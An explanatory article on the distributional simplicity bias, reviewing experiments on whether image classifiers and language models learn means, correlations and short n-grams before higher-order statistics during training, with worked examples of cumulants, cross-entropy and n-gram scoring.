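# The Order in Which Neural Networks Learn the Statistics of Their Training Data, and Whether It Explains Training Stages

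## What are low-order and high-order statistics of data?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network does well on a set of example data. Networks tend to learn simple regularities in the data first, such as the average brightness of an image or the frequency of a word, and more complex ones later. Researchers call this tendency the distributional simplicity bias. If it holds widely, it can be used to estimate what a network has learned by a given point in training. It may also explain why training often appears to pass through developmental stages, periods that each have a characteristic change in the network's behaviour or internal structure.

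In this research, a regularity is simple, or low-order, if it shows up when one looks at very few parts of the input at a time. For example, the average of one pixel is low-order, while a relation that appears only when one looks at five pixels together is high-order.

### How networks train

Training a network means reducing its loss, a number that measures how badly its outputs fit the right answers. Gradient descent calculates, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it. Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, does this with a small random batch of examples at each step, and a training run repeats the step many thousands of times. A checkpoint is a copy of the network saved at one of those steps. Most of the evidence about learning order comes from running the same test on different checkpoints,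 such as those from step 500 and step 50,000.

The two kinds of network that matter most here are image classifiers and language models. An image classifier takes in pixel values and outputs a label such as "cat" or "truck". A language model takes in text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. It is trained by next-token prediction, in which gradient descent adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the true next token.

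### Moments and cumulants

If every example in a dataset is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, each position in the list is a variable. A moment is a product of these variables averaged over all examples, and E[·] denotes the average. The first-order moments are the means, E[x], one for each variable. The second-order moments are the average products of two variables, E[xy], and the third-order moments are the average products of three, E[xyz].

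Moments have a drawback, which is that higher ones partly repeat lower ones. Suppose two pixels are each white (1) in half the images and black (0) in the other half. If they have nothing to do with each other, E[xy] is still 0.25, simply because both are white a quarter of the time by chance. If they always match, E[xy] is 0.5. To isolate the relation between them one subtracts what the means already account for:

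E[xy] − E[x]E[y]

This is the covariance, which comes to 0 for the unrelated pixels and 0.25 for the matching ones. The covariance is also the second-order cumulant. A cumulant is the part of a moment that lower-order statistics do not already account for, and at third order the same subtraction takes more terms:

E[xyz] − E[x]E[yz] − E[y]E[xz] − E[z]E[xy] + 2E[x]E[y]E[z]

For a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve extended to many variables, every cumulant above the second order is zero, so its means and covariances determine it completely. Apart from the distribution of a constant, no other distribution has only finitely many nonzero cumulants.

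The third order can hold information that no amount of looking at pairs will reveal, and a small example shows it. Let x and y be two fair coin tosses, each +1 or −1, and let z be their product. Four cases are equally likely:

| x | y | z = xy | xyz |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |

Each column for x, y and z has two plus signs and two minus signs, so all three means are 0. The pairwise averages are also 0. E[xy] is the mean of z, which is 0, and E[xz] equals E[x·xy], which reduces to E[y] = 0 because x² is always 1. In the same way, E[yz] reduces to E[x] = 0. But E[xyz] is 1, and because every lower-order term in the formula above is zero, the third-order cumulant is also 1. Means and correlations alone therefore can't distinguish these variables from three independent fair coin flips. Guessing z from x alone or from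 y alone is no better than chance, although x and y together determine z.

Real images are less extreme, but their higher orders seem to carry information about what they depict. In *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, Batterman and Woodward (2025) studied MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with every pixel reduced to black or white. For each digit, they mapped how often two pixels a given shift apart are both white, and then how often a third pixel, at a fixed offset from the first, is white as well. The digits were distinctly easier to tell apart in the three-pixel maps than in the two-pixel ones, though this is a judgement by eye from plots. The three-pixel quantity is also a moment rather than a cumulant, so some of the information in it may already be present at lower orders.

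Statistics above the second order are hard to work with in practice because there are so many of them. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) used colour images of 64 by 64 pixels, or 12,288 numbers each. Such images have 12,288 means and a covariance table of about 150 million entries. The full third-order table would have taken nearly eight terabytes to store, more than their hardware could hold. Most experiments on learning order in images therefore control the first two orders exactly and treat higher orders more loosely.

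### N-grams and cross-entropy

The traditional statistics of text are based on n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive tokens. A unigram is one token, a bigram is two, and a trigram is three. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, also use "n-gram" for a predictor that uses only the last n − 1 tokens and estimates probabilities by counting. A bigram predictor estimates the probability that b follows a by dividing the number of times "a b" occurs by the number of times a occurs with something after it. In one of their examples, a set of 9,332 queries to a restaurant information system in Berkeley, "i" occurs 2,533 times and "want" follows it 827 times, so the estimated probability is 0.33.

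A complete calculation fits on a corpus of eleven tokens:

*the cat saw the dog and the dog saw the cat*

The first token has nothing before it, so the predictors are scored only on the other ten. Among those ten, "the" occurs three times, "cat", "saw" and "dog" twice each, and "and" once. The unigram predictor ignores the context, so it always gives these words probabilities of 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. The bigram predictor uses the preceding token. "Cat" and "dog" each follow "the" twice, so each gets probability 0.5 after "the". "And" and "saw" each follow "dog" once, so each gets 0.5 after "dog". Only one distinct token follows each of "saw", "and" and "cat", so that token gets probability 1.

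Cross-entropy scores such a predictor. For each token, take the probability p that the predictor gave to the token that actually came, compute −log₂ p, and average. A token predicted with certainty costs 0 bits, one given probability 1/2 costs 1 bit, and one given 1/4 costs 2. The results for the toy corpus are these:

| Predictor | Cross-entropy (bits per token) |
|---|---|
| All five words equally likely | 2.32 |
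| Unigram | 2.25 |
| Bigram | 0.60 |

The last figure follows because six of the ten tokens contribute 1 bit each and the other four contribute 0. A neural language model's loss is this quantity, usually computed with natural logarithms instead of base 2.

The drop from 2.25 to 0.60 overstates how well the bigram predictor works, because its counts come from the same text it predicts. In a large corpus the gain is smaller but still substantial. Belrose and colleagues counted n-grams in the Pile, a large public text collection, and computed the entropy of the resulting distributions, which is the lowest cross-entropy any predictor could reach on text drawn from them. The entropy was 2.89 bits per byte for unigrams and 2.04 for bigrams.

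### Why word-pair frequencies are second-order moments

Words, unlike pixels, are not numbers, so it is not obvious that claims about moments apply to text. Belrose and colleagues proved a theorem showing how they do. The theorem uses one-hot encoding, the usual way of presenting tokens to a network. With a vocabulary of V words, each token becomes a list of V entries, all 0 except for a 1 marking which word it is, and a sequence becomes these lists joined end to end. In their example, the vocabulary has just "apple" and "pear", and "apple apple pear" becomes (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1).

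Each entry is now 1 if a given token is at a given position and 0 otherwise. The product of two entries is 1 only if both are 1, so its average over many sequences is the fraction of sequences in which both tokens are at their given positions. For example, the average product of the entries for token a at position i and token b at position i + 1 is the frequency of the bigram ab at that position. The moments of the encoded text are exactly the n-gram frequencies of this kind.

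We can check this on the toy corpus, which has ten overlapping two-token windows ("the cat", "cat saw", "saw the" and so on). The entry for "the" in first position has mean 0.4, and the entry for "cat" in second position has mean 0.2. Their product averages 0.2, because two of the ten windows are "the cat". Dividing that average by 0.4 gives the bigram predictor's probability of 0.5. The covariance is 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.12, which is positive because the pair occurs more often than it would if the two words were independent. For "the the", which never occurs, the covariance is −0.12.

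The two positions need not be adjacent. The average of "pear at position 1" times "apple at position 3" is the probability of that pair with any token in between. Linguists call a pattern with a gap like this a skip-gram, and it is second-order, just like an ordinary bigram. The theorem covers skip-grams, but Belrose and colleagues left them out of the experiments in the same paper because of the memory and storage they would need. The experiments' findings about language models therefore apply only to unbroken runs of tokens.

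A language model multiplies each one-hot list by a table of weights to get a shorter list of numbers, the token's embedding. A second theorem in the paper shows that if two bodies of text have the same n-gram frequencies up to order k, their embeddings have the same moments up to order k. The proof doesn't show the converse, although people often summarise the result as an equivalence. When embeddings have far fewer entries than the vocabulary has words, texts with different word frequencies can share the same average embedding.

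### Four things that "order" can mean

Papers on this subject use "order", "n" and "complexity" for several different quantities, which rise and fall together in easy cases but not in the more interesting ones.

| Regularity | Order of the moment | Shortest n-gram that contains it | Tokens that interact | Distance, first to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often "cat" occurs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "the" directly before "cat" | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
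| "the", any token, then "saw" | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| "the cat saw" | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| An opening bracket and its partner 200 tokens later | 2 | 201 | 2 | 200 |

The order of a moment differs from the number of interacting variables only when a variable appears more than once in the product. For example, the average of one pixel's brightness cubed is a third-order moment that involves a single pixel. Repetition makes no difference with one-hot entries, because raising 0 or 1 to a power doesn't change it. It rarely matters in images, because almost all products combine different variables. An image with 12,288 inputs has 12,288 squares but about 75 million pairs of different inputs. From here on, a statistic of order k is an average that involves k different input variables jointly.

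The n of an n-gram is the number of tokens it spans, which can be greater than the order of the statistics a predictor uses. A trigram predictor may beat a bigram predictor because it captures a true three-way relation, like the one among the three coins, or because it captures a pairwise relation between the predicted token and the token two places back. So when a network's predictions start to resemble those of a trigram predictor, the network has begun to use a longer stretch of text, but it may not have begun to use a higher-order statistic.

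The order of a statistic is also separate from the distance between the variables it involves. Jurafsky and Martin note that the next word can depend on events arbitrarily far back, so no fixed n captures everything. The bracket in the table shows that a very distant dependence can still be second-order. *Unlearnable phases of matter* (2026), a paper on which probability distributions neural networks fail to learn, treats order and distance separately. It hypothesises that networks that predict variables one after another favour distributions built from interactions among few variables. It hypothesises an additional preference for interactions among neighbours only for architectures in which nearness matters, such as shallow convolutional networks and recurrent networks.

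### Statistics of the corpus and statistics of the context

All the frequencies so far are corpus statistics, which are regularities of the whole training set that a network can store in its weights. A language model can also use context statistics, which it estimates from the text in its input. Suppose a short story has a character named Tamsin Vorley. If the training data never contained that bigram, the weights hold no count for it. But once the story has used the full name, a capable language model can guess "Vorley" when "Tamsin" appears again.

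In-context learning is the ability to predict better by using what came earlier in the input. Belrose and colleagues measure it as a drop in loss from early to late positions in a sequence. Transformer language models contain attention heads, components that let the computation at one position use information from earlier positions. One known mechanism behind in-context learning is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Position* for studying how models develop during training, call it arguably the most thoroughly studied mechanism in large language models.

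This distinction makes it harder to rank statistics by order. Within the story, the induction head applies the bigram statistic that "Vorley" follows "Tamsin". Across the corpus, the regularity is that if token B followed token A earlier in a text, B tends to follow A when A appears again. This relates four tokens (the earlier pair, the current token and the next one), with no fixed distance between the two pairs, and it holds whatever A and B are. The same behaviour is therefore second-order in the context and fourth-order in the corpus. A model that predicts word pairs well may be recalling them from training or counting them as it reads, so a test of learning order has to distinguish the two.

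### The conjecture

Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023) named the distributional simplicity bias in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*. They conjectured that any parametric model (one with adjustable weights) trained on a classification task with SGD "discriminates its inputs using increasingly higher-order input statistics as training progresses". A network learning to sort images into classes, for example, would first rely on differences between the classes' means, then also on differences between their covariances, and only later on higher-order statistics.

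A high-order regularity is present in the data from the first training step, and the conjecture is about when the network begins to use it, meaning when it begins to affect the network's answers. Belrose and colleagues defined use by two conditions that an experimenter can test. A model uses statistics up to order k if changing those statistics changes its answers accordingly, and if removing the information in all higher orders does not harm its performance.

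The original conjecture covers only classification. Refinetti and colleagues tested it on a single image dataset, CIFAR-10, and named language as a direction for later work, which Belrose and colleagues took up in 2024. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) has since reported the same bias in diffusion models, image generators that learn by removing noise from pictures. The wording has also become more confident. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, states without qualification that networks trained with SGD learn low-order statistics before higher-order ones. It doesn't mention the restriction to classification or use the word "conjecture".

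The distributional simplicity bias describes which properties of the data shape the rule that a network computes. Two older ideas sound similar but describe the rule itself. One is that networks learn simple functions before complicated ones, and the other is that they learn slowly varying (low-frequency) functions before rapidly varying ones. The properties that shape the rule can change even when the rule doesn't become more complex. Refinetti and colleagues showed this with a single artificial neuron that separates two classes by a straight line throughout training. The direction of the line depends first on the class means, then on the covariances, and finally on higher-order cumulants.

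## Do image classifiers use averages and correlations before finer structure?

Refinetti and colleagues could track their single neuron's dividing line with equations, but those equations do not readily extend even to a two-layer network. For larger image classifiers, the evidence comes from experiments. In the two main ones, Refinetti's group trained networks on artificial images and tested them on real ones, while Belrose and colleagues did the reverse.

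### Training on clones of the data

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. In 2022 Refinetti and colleagues built several clones of it, artificial datasets that each match its statistics more closely than the last. They trained the same network on CIFAR-10 and on each clone, always from the same initial weights, and measured each trained network's accuracy on real CIFAR-10 test images. The main experiment used ResNet18, a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image.

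One clone was drawn from Gaussian distributions. Another came from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network learns to make images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. The third was cifar5m, an existing set of images from a diffusion model.

| Clone | Source of the images | What it copies | Steps for which accuracy matched real-data training |
|---|---|---|---|
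| Gaussian mixture | One Gaussian per class | Each class's mean and covariance | about 50 |
| GAN | One GAN per class | The same, plus some higher-order structure | about 1,000 |
| cifar5m | A diffusion model, with labels from a separate classifier | Higher-order structure, more accurately | about 2,000 |

Each step used 128 images, so 50 steps covered about an eighth of the 50,000 training images, and 2,000 steps made about five passes through them. Full training took 200 passes.

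The Gaussian images share the class means and covariances of the real ones and almost nothing else. At step 50, the network trained on real photographs did no better on real test images than the network trained only on Gaussian images. If it had already gained something from higher-order structure, such as the shape of a wheel, it would have done better, so means and covariances are enough to account for its accuracy up to that point. Once the two networks' accuracy curves separate, the network trained on real photographs is benefiting from something that the Gaussian images lack.

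Two networks can have the same accuracy while getting different images right, so equal accuracy is weaker evidence than equal answers. The Gaussian clone is also imperfect, because Refinetti's group clipped pixel values to the range 0 to 255, which slightly changes the means and covariances. Flaws like this should make the curves separate sooner, so they are unlikely to explain why the curves match.

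The separation could also arise if the network were still using only means and covariances, but for several subgroups within each class. To check this, the researchers merged CIFAR-10 into two broad classes, one with five kinds of animal and the other with vehicles and birds. They made one clone with a single Gaussian for each broad class and another with a Gaussian for each of the ten original classes. LeNet, a small convolutional network, matched real-data training for the same number of steps on both clones. The finer mixture helped only later, which suggests that the simple clone first fell short because it lacked higher-order structure within the classes.

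### Why exact clones stop at the second order

The ideal next clone would match the first three cumulants of the data and set all the others to zero. No such distribution exists, and a short argument shows why. Take a single pixel X with variance κ₂ and third cumulant κ₃, and suppose that all its higher cumulants are zero. Now reweight the distribution, multiplying the probability of each value x by e^(tx) and rescaling so that the total is 1. The variance after reweighting is the second derivative of log E[e^(tX)] with respect to t. The cumulants are the coefficients in the power series of that logarithm, so with only three of them the variance comes to:

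κ₂ + κ₃t

If κ₃ is not zero, some value of t makes this negative, which is impossible for a variance. For example, with κ₂ = 1 and κ₃ = 0.5, t = −3 gives −0.5. So if the third cumulant is nonzero, some higher cumulant must be nonzero too.

Refinetti and colleagues used generative networks for this reason, but standard GANs made attractive images with the wrong covariances and sometimes the wrong means. A variant, the Wasserstein GAN, came much closer to the right values. To check image quality, they tested a ResNet18 with 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and it classified 80% of the GAN images correctly. The long match with cifar5m therefore shows that training on a more faithful copy tracks training on the real images for longer, but it doesn't show which order of statistic is responsible.

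The curves for the GAN clone and cifar5m also stayed together long after both had diverged from the Gaussian curve. The two clones probably differ in their third- and fourth-order cumulants, so their curves should have separated quickly if the networks were using all of that information. Refinetti's group infer that only part of each higher-order cumulant matters at that stage. If so, networks do not finish learning one order before they start on the next.

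### Other networks, and one odd result

The same pattern appeared in LeNet, the much deeper DenseNet121 and a vision transformer, which treats an image as a sequence of patches. The transformer has no convolutions, so convolution is unlikely to be the cause.

The order could instead come from the random weights that networks start with. A sum of many inputs with independent random weights tends to look Gaussian whatever the inputs are, which might hide higher-order structure at first. To test this, Refinetti and colleagues repeated the experiment with a ResNet18 already trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Its starting weights were large and strongly correlated. It went through the clones in the same order, although it learned faster and reached a final accuracy of 88%, against 85% for the same architecture trained from scratch.

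After long training, a simple two-layer network without convolutions did better on real images when trained on the Gaussian clone than when trained on the GAN images, although the GAN images look far more like photographs. The researchers argue that such a network benefits more from precise means and covariances than from the higher-order structure that a GAN adds. LeNet already did better with the GAN images, so a more realistic clone is a better training set only for a network that can use the extra realism.

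A partial repeat on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, gave less clear results. The two-layer network and LeNet again matched the Gaussian clone at the start, but the deeper networks separated from it very early. One possible reason is that each class has only 500 training images, too few to estimate its covariances well. The group lacked the computing power to train 100 GANs, so they could not test a better clone. Batterman and Woodward take the clone experiments as evidence that networks find higher-order correlations, but call the results somewhat preliminary.

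### Testing on altered images

Belrose and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers on unaltered real images, then tested checkpoints on images with altered statistics. The classifiers were mainly Swin Transformer V2 and ConvNeXt V2, a convolutional network. They altered the test images in two ways, one for each of their criteria for use. "Grafting" gives images of one class the low-order statistics of another, and "deleting" removes the information in the higher orders.

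To graft the first-order statistics of one class onto images of another, they used quantile normalisation, which treats each pixel position separately. For example, when a dog picture is edited to match goldfish pictures, a pixel brighter than 80% of dog pictures at that position gets the value that is brighter than 80% of goldfish pictures there. This leaves the relations between pixels largely intact. In their example, an edited Pekinese is still plainly a dog, but its fur has a reddish tint.

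Grafting covariances as well requires changing all the pixels together. Let the source class have mean m₁ and covariance table C₁, and the target class m₂ and C₂. Gaussian optimal transport replaces an image x with

T(x) = M(x − m₁) + m₂, where M = C₁^(−1/2) (C₁^(1/2) C₂ C₁^(1/2))^(1/2) C₁^(−1/2)

Here C^(1/2) is the matrix that gives C when multiplied by itself, and C^(−1/2) is its inverse. The edited images have mean m₂ because x − m₁ averages to zero. Their covariance is MC₁M, which reduces to C₂ after substituting the formula for M. The edit reaches the target mean and covariance even if the original images are not Gaussian, and it changes the images less than any other edit that does so, measured by average squared distance.

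With a single pixel, M is the target's standard deviation divided by the source's. If the source has mean 100 and standard deviation 20, and the target has mean 150 and standard deviation 10, then M is 0.5 and a value of 120 becomes 0.5 × (120 − 100) + 150 = 160. The value stays one standard deviation above the mean.

The score for grafted images is the share of them that the network assigns to the target class. Random guessing would give 10%, and a network that confidently recognised the original object would score much lower. On CIFAR-10, every architecture's score rose well above 10% early in training. ConvNeXt's score on images with grafted means and covariances peaked at over 40% after 1,024 steps. Its score on quantile-normalised images peaked after 512 steps. These step counts are not comparable with those from the clone experiments, because Belrose's group used a different optimiser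 for these networks and raised the learning rate gradually over the first 2,000 steps.

For deletion they used maximum-entropy samples, which come from the most random distribution with the specified statistics. If only the mean and covariance are specified, that distribution is Gaussian. To keep just first-order information, they drew each pixel independently from its own distribution within the class. They also made samples that matched second- or third-order statistics while staying within the range of valid pixel values, by adjusting a batch of artificial images to fit the statistics while maximizing an estimate of the randomness. This avoids the problem with third-order clones because the higher cumulants can be nonzero, as long as they add as little information as possible. For their largest dataset, however, matching the second order took about a minute on one graphics processor, while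 matching the third took 36 hours.

Accuracy on the first-order samples peaked earlier in training, and at a lower level, than accuracy on the second-order samples. On some datasets, early checkpoints classified images with independently drawn pixels more accurately than real test images. A likely reason is that independent noise in thousands of pixels averages out, whereas the differences between real photographs of one class are large and correlated across pixels.

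### The later fall in sensitivity

Both effects faded by the end of training, when accuracy on the altered CIFAR-10 images had dropped sharply, often to below chance. Belrose and colleagues saw some decline on every dataset, and model size made little difference.

Despite the decline, the networks may still use averages and correlations to classify ordinary photographs, where these statistics and the shapes point to the same class. In a grafted image they point to different classes, so a falling score shows only that shapes now count for more. A deleted image has no such conflict, but it bears little resemblance to a photograph, and a trained network may handle it badly simply because it is so unfamiliar.

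How far the scores fall depends on the dataset. They barely fell on MNIST's handwritten digits or on Fashion MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures, probably because means and covariances are enough to generate recognisable digits, so the artificial images stay close to the real ones. Results on CIFARNet, a set of 200,000 larger images that the group built for the study, were much like those on CIFAR-10, but scores on second-order samples peaked somewhat lower. The group suggest that networks may start using higher-order statistics sooner when images have more pixels.

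The clearest exception was SVHN, a collection of house numbers photographed from the street. No network ever beat chance on its first-order samples. The numbers come in so many colours, fonts and backgrounds that average brightness probably carries little information about the digit, in which case a network couldn't start by using the class means to tell digits apart.

The clone experiments show which statistics are enough to reach a given accuracy on real photographs. They can't show whether a network trained on real data relied on those statistics, or reveal its later shift away from them. Grafting can show both, because it changes the input to an ordinary trained network and records whether the answer changes, but its test images are unnatural, a problem the clone experiments avoid. Neither method settles whether networks learn low-order statistics first because they are low-order or because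 they are frequent, an alternative Biderman and colleagues raise.

### Training without the simple statistics

A third approach is to remove the simple statistics from the training images and see whether learning slows down. Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, edited image datasets so that every class had the same mean, and in other versions also the same or nearly the same covariance. They measured difficulty by the area under the learning curve, which adds up the loss on held-out images as the training set grows. Higher numbers mean slower learning. These are their averages for CIFAR-10 with every pixel position rescaled to the same mean and spread:

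| Network | Unedited | Equal class means | Means and covariances nearly equal, by direct optimisation | Means and covariances equal, by a separate formula for each class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 7.14 | 8.49 | 10.02 | 11.41 |
| LeNet | 5.62 | 6.59 | 8.71 | 8.68 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.09 | 5.20 | 5.37 | 1.67 |
| Swin V2 | 8.18 | 9.00 | 9.29 | 9.08 |

Equalising the class means slowed learning in every architecture and dataset tested, although for ConvNeXt in this table the difference is within the margin of error. Class means are a low-order statistic that networks evidently benefit from but do not need in order to learn.

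The results for covariances, including the 1.67 for ConvNeXt, were mixed because Quirke and Belrose had to transform each class differently to make the covariances exactly equal. Valid pixel values fill a box, and each transformation slanted that box differently, so a network could identify the class from the box's shape. ConvNeXt and Swin at first learned these images more slowly than any others. After about 16 passes through the data, their loss suddenly fell, and it ended lower than on unedited images. Quirke and Belrose call this "backfiring".

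Because the method backfired, we can't use the experiment to measure how much covariances matter. The timing still fits the distributional simplicity bias, because the accidental clue lay entirely in higher-order statistics and the networks found it late. A milder method applied the same transformation to every class, so it could not leak labels in this way. It usually slowed learning less than equalising the means alone, even though it also equalised the means. Removing the directions in which the classes differed most in variance apparently made the remaining information easier to learn.

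### Evidence from larger datasets

The original experiments are hard to scale up. A clone of the full ImageNet would need a generative model for each of its 1,000 classes. The computation for Gaussian optimal transport grows with the sixth power of an image's side length, so doubling the side length multiplies the computation by 64. Follow-up work in 2025 and 2026 has either stayed at a small scale or used less direct tests.

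In *Learning Beyond the Gaussian Data*, Üre, Demir and Doğan (2026) trained a two-layer network to distinguish Gaussian noise from artificial data whose higher-order cumulants they could adjust, including imitations of T-shirt pictures from Fashion MNIST. The network used means and covariances first and higher-order information later. Like the Gaussian clone, their test compares the first two orders with everything above them, so it can't show whether the network learns third-order statistics before fourth-order ones.

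*Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs* (Ricci, Bardone and Goldt, 2025) tracked the first-layer filters of AlexNet, DenseNet121 and ResNet18 during training on ImageNet. It measured the excess kurtosis of the filters' outputs, a fourth-order quantity that is zero for a Gaussian. Kurtosis stayed near zero early on, then rose sharply between 1,000 and 10,000 steps as the filters became edge detectors. (*A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* puts the first use of higher-order correlations in image generators at about 1,000 steps.) The rise is consistent with the networks using averages and correlations first, but kurtosis would start near zero anyway because random filters give nearly Gaussian outputs. The measurement also describes what the filters respond to, which may differ from what determines the network's answers.

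*A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (Ricci, Merger and Goldt, 2026) tested the answers directly, though on simpler images. Any image is a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). If a set of images has the same statistics everywhere in the frame, as textures roughly do, the amplitudes determine the correlations between pairs of pixels, and the phases affect only statistics that involve three or more pixels. When the researchers combined the phases of a bird photograph with the amplitudes of a snake photograph, the result looked like a noisy bird.

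In one experiment, a small two-layer network learned to tell cotton from lace and was tested during training on images whose phases had been swapped between the two classes. At first the swap made almost no difference, so the network was relying on amplitudes. Later its performance on the swapped images got worse, so it had begun to use the phases. The swap moves the higher-order information and leaves the pairwise information in place, which is the reverse of a grafting experiment.

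Another experiment trained a ResNet18 on altered images from ten broad classes of ImageNet. The swap test was not run on ImageNet or CIFAR-100. Setting all Fourier amplitudes to the same value, which removes the usual pairwise correlations, delayed the start of learning. Giving every image the same natural-looking amplitudes made learning faster. Pairwise statistics can therefore speed up the learning of higher-order ones even when they are the same for every class and so can't help to tell the classes apart.

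## Do language models learn word frequencies, then word pairs, then longer sequences?

Text allows a finer comparison than most image experiments, which can only separate the first two orders from everything above them. Researchers can count n-grams of several lengths and see which length a language model's predictions resemble most at each checkpoint. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) is the broadest study of this kind, covering 1,418 model instances, each one model at one checkpoint. In all the models, predictions came to resemble word frequencies first, then two-word sequences, and then sequences of three, four and five words.

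Most of the instances come from Pythia, a family of transformers whose developers published checkpoints from throughout training. The Pythia models have between 14 million and 12 billion parameters (weights), and all were trained on the Pile. Others are GPT-2 models with 117 or 345 million parameters, trained on a collection of web pages called OpenWebText. The last 18 are six small transformers, six Mamba models and six RWKV models, which the researchers trained themselves to compare architectures. Mamba and RWKV read text one token at a time and carry forward a running summary of it, instead of using the usual kind of attention heads.

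### Comparing a model with n-gram counts

Michaelov's group tested the models on 77,999 words from web sentences that appear in none of the training corpora. Each word was at least the fifth in its sentence. The group recorded the log-probability that each checkpoint gave each word, then calculated what n-gram predictors of one to five words would have given it, using counts from the model's training corpus.

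For the counts they used infini-gram, a search tool that returns the number of times any sequence occurs in a corpus. Even in a huge corpus, many sensible five-word sequences never occur, and a plain count would give them a probability of zero. A method called Stupid Backoff deals with this by dropping the most distant word of the context and applying a penalty of 0.4:

S(w | c) = count(c w) / count(c) if "c w" occurs, otherwise 0.4 × S(w | c′)

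Here c is the preceding n − 1 words, and c′ is c without its first word. In the toy corpus from earlier ("the cat saw the dog and the dog saw the cat"), "and the" occurs once, followed by "dog", so the trigram score for "dog" after "and the" is 1. "And the cat" never occurs, so the score for "cat" is 0.4 times its bigram score of 0.5, or 0.2. These two scores alone add up to more than 1, so they aren't true probabilities. The method still works about as well as more careful ones on very large corpora.

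The final step was to correlate the model's log-probabilities with those of each n-gram predictor. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of log-probabilities, plotted against each other, fall exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

### Five peaks in the same order

The correlation with unigram scores peaked first, followed by those with bigram, trigram, 4-gram and 5-gram scores. As training went on, predictions moved towards the longer n-grams and away from the shorter ones. Larger models moved further from the shorter n-grams than small models did, but ended up only slightly closer to the longer ones.

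From step 80 onwards, the predictions of the 18 specially trained models also correlated with one another at 0.93 or higher, even between a transformer and a recurrent network. Attention is therefore unlikely to be the cause of the order. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the main cause may be next-word prediction. Their evidence for other architectures is limited to models with 130 to 169 million parameters, trained for 4,000 steps on about 2 billion tokens. All the test sentences were in English.

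The order was more consistent than the timing. The models trained on OpenWebText processed about 0.5 million tokens per step, compared with 2 million for Pythia, yet they generally went through the sequence in fewer steps. Larger Pythia models went through it earlier than smaller ones, but of the two sizes of GPT-2, the smaller went through it earlier. We therefore need to know something about the training run to predict which n-gram length to expect from a checkpoint's step number or token count.

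### The lasting effect of word frequency

N-gram scores of different lengths are correlated, since common words tend to be likely in most contexts. A model could therefore appear to follow word frequency only because it follows 5-grams. In a second experiment, Michaelov's group separated the two with a linear regression that predicted the model's log-probability for each word from its unigram score, its 5-gram score and its similarity in meaning to the words before it, all taken together. They measured similarity with fastText, a set of word vectors in which the vectors for words with related meanings point in similar directions.

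They put all the variables on a common scale, so each coefficient gives the change in the model's log-probability, in standard deviations, when one predictor rises by one standard deviation and the other two stay fixed. The coefficients changed in three phases:

| Phase | Unigram coefficient | 5-gram coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rises sharply from about zero to its peak | Dips slightly below zero |
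| 2 | Falls | Rises sharply |
| 3 | Levels off | Levels off |

The coefficient for similarity in meaning became positive early and stayed positive. The unigram coefficient also stayed above zero after its fall, so when two words have the same 5-gram score in some context, a trained model still tends to give the word that is more common overall a higher probability. Small models had a larger remaining unigram coefficient than big models and a smaller 5-gram coefficient.

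Some of the remaining effect could come from errors in the 5-gram scores. The corpus may contain a given five-word sequence only once or twice, or not at all, which makes the score a rough estimate. Even an ideal predictor would seem to rely on word frequency, because frequency helps to correct the rough estimates. But these errors can't explain the difference between small and large Pythia models, because the scores were the same for all of them.

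At the peak of the unigram phase, the three predictors together explained 86% to 98% of the variance in a model's log-probabilities, depending on the model. Models in this early phase therefore come close to predicting words by their frequency alone. The fit then fell sharply, but after the first few dozen steps of training (somewhat more in the two smallest models) it never went below 50%, even in the largest models late in training. By the end of training, these simple measures leave up to half of the variation in the largest models' predictions unexplained.

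### Earlier evidence from GPT-2

Michaelov's study extended *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* by Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), who trained five GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters, each with different initial weights and a different data order. They measured the loss on each of a million tokens of unseen text at 222 checkpoints. The models resembled a unigram predictor most closely at around step 1,000, and their resemblance to 2-, 3-, 4- and 5-gram predictors peaked later, in that order. Others had already reported the first part of this sequence, including Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei, who studied an older type of recurrent network in 2016.

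The change is easy to see in the text that the models generated. These are continuations of "This is" from one set of checkpoints:

| Step | Tokens seen | Continuation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Unrelated words, such as "gush liqueur Defense trophies" |
| 100 | 3.3 million | A long row of commas |
| 1,000 | 33 million | "a few of the first of the same of the world's" and so on |
| 10,000 | 330 million | "a great way to make a difference in your life." |

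At step 100, 99.8% of all generated tokens were "the", a comma or a full stop. At step 1,000, 86.5% of the continuations contained the phrase "of the first". The sampling method favoured the most likely tokens, so it exaggerated the repetition. Even so, the models were already producing common short phrases at about the time their predictions were closest to plain word frequencies. The phases therefore overlap, as they seem to in image classifiers.

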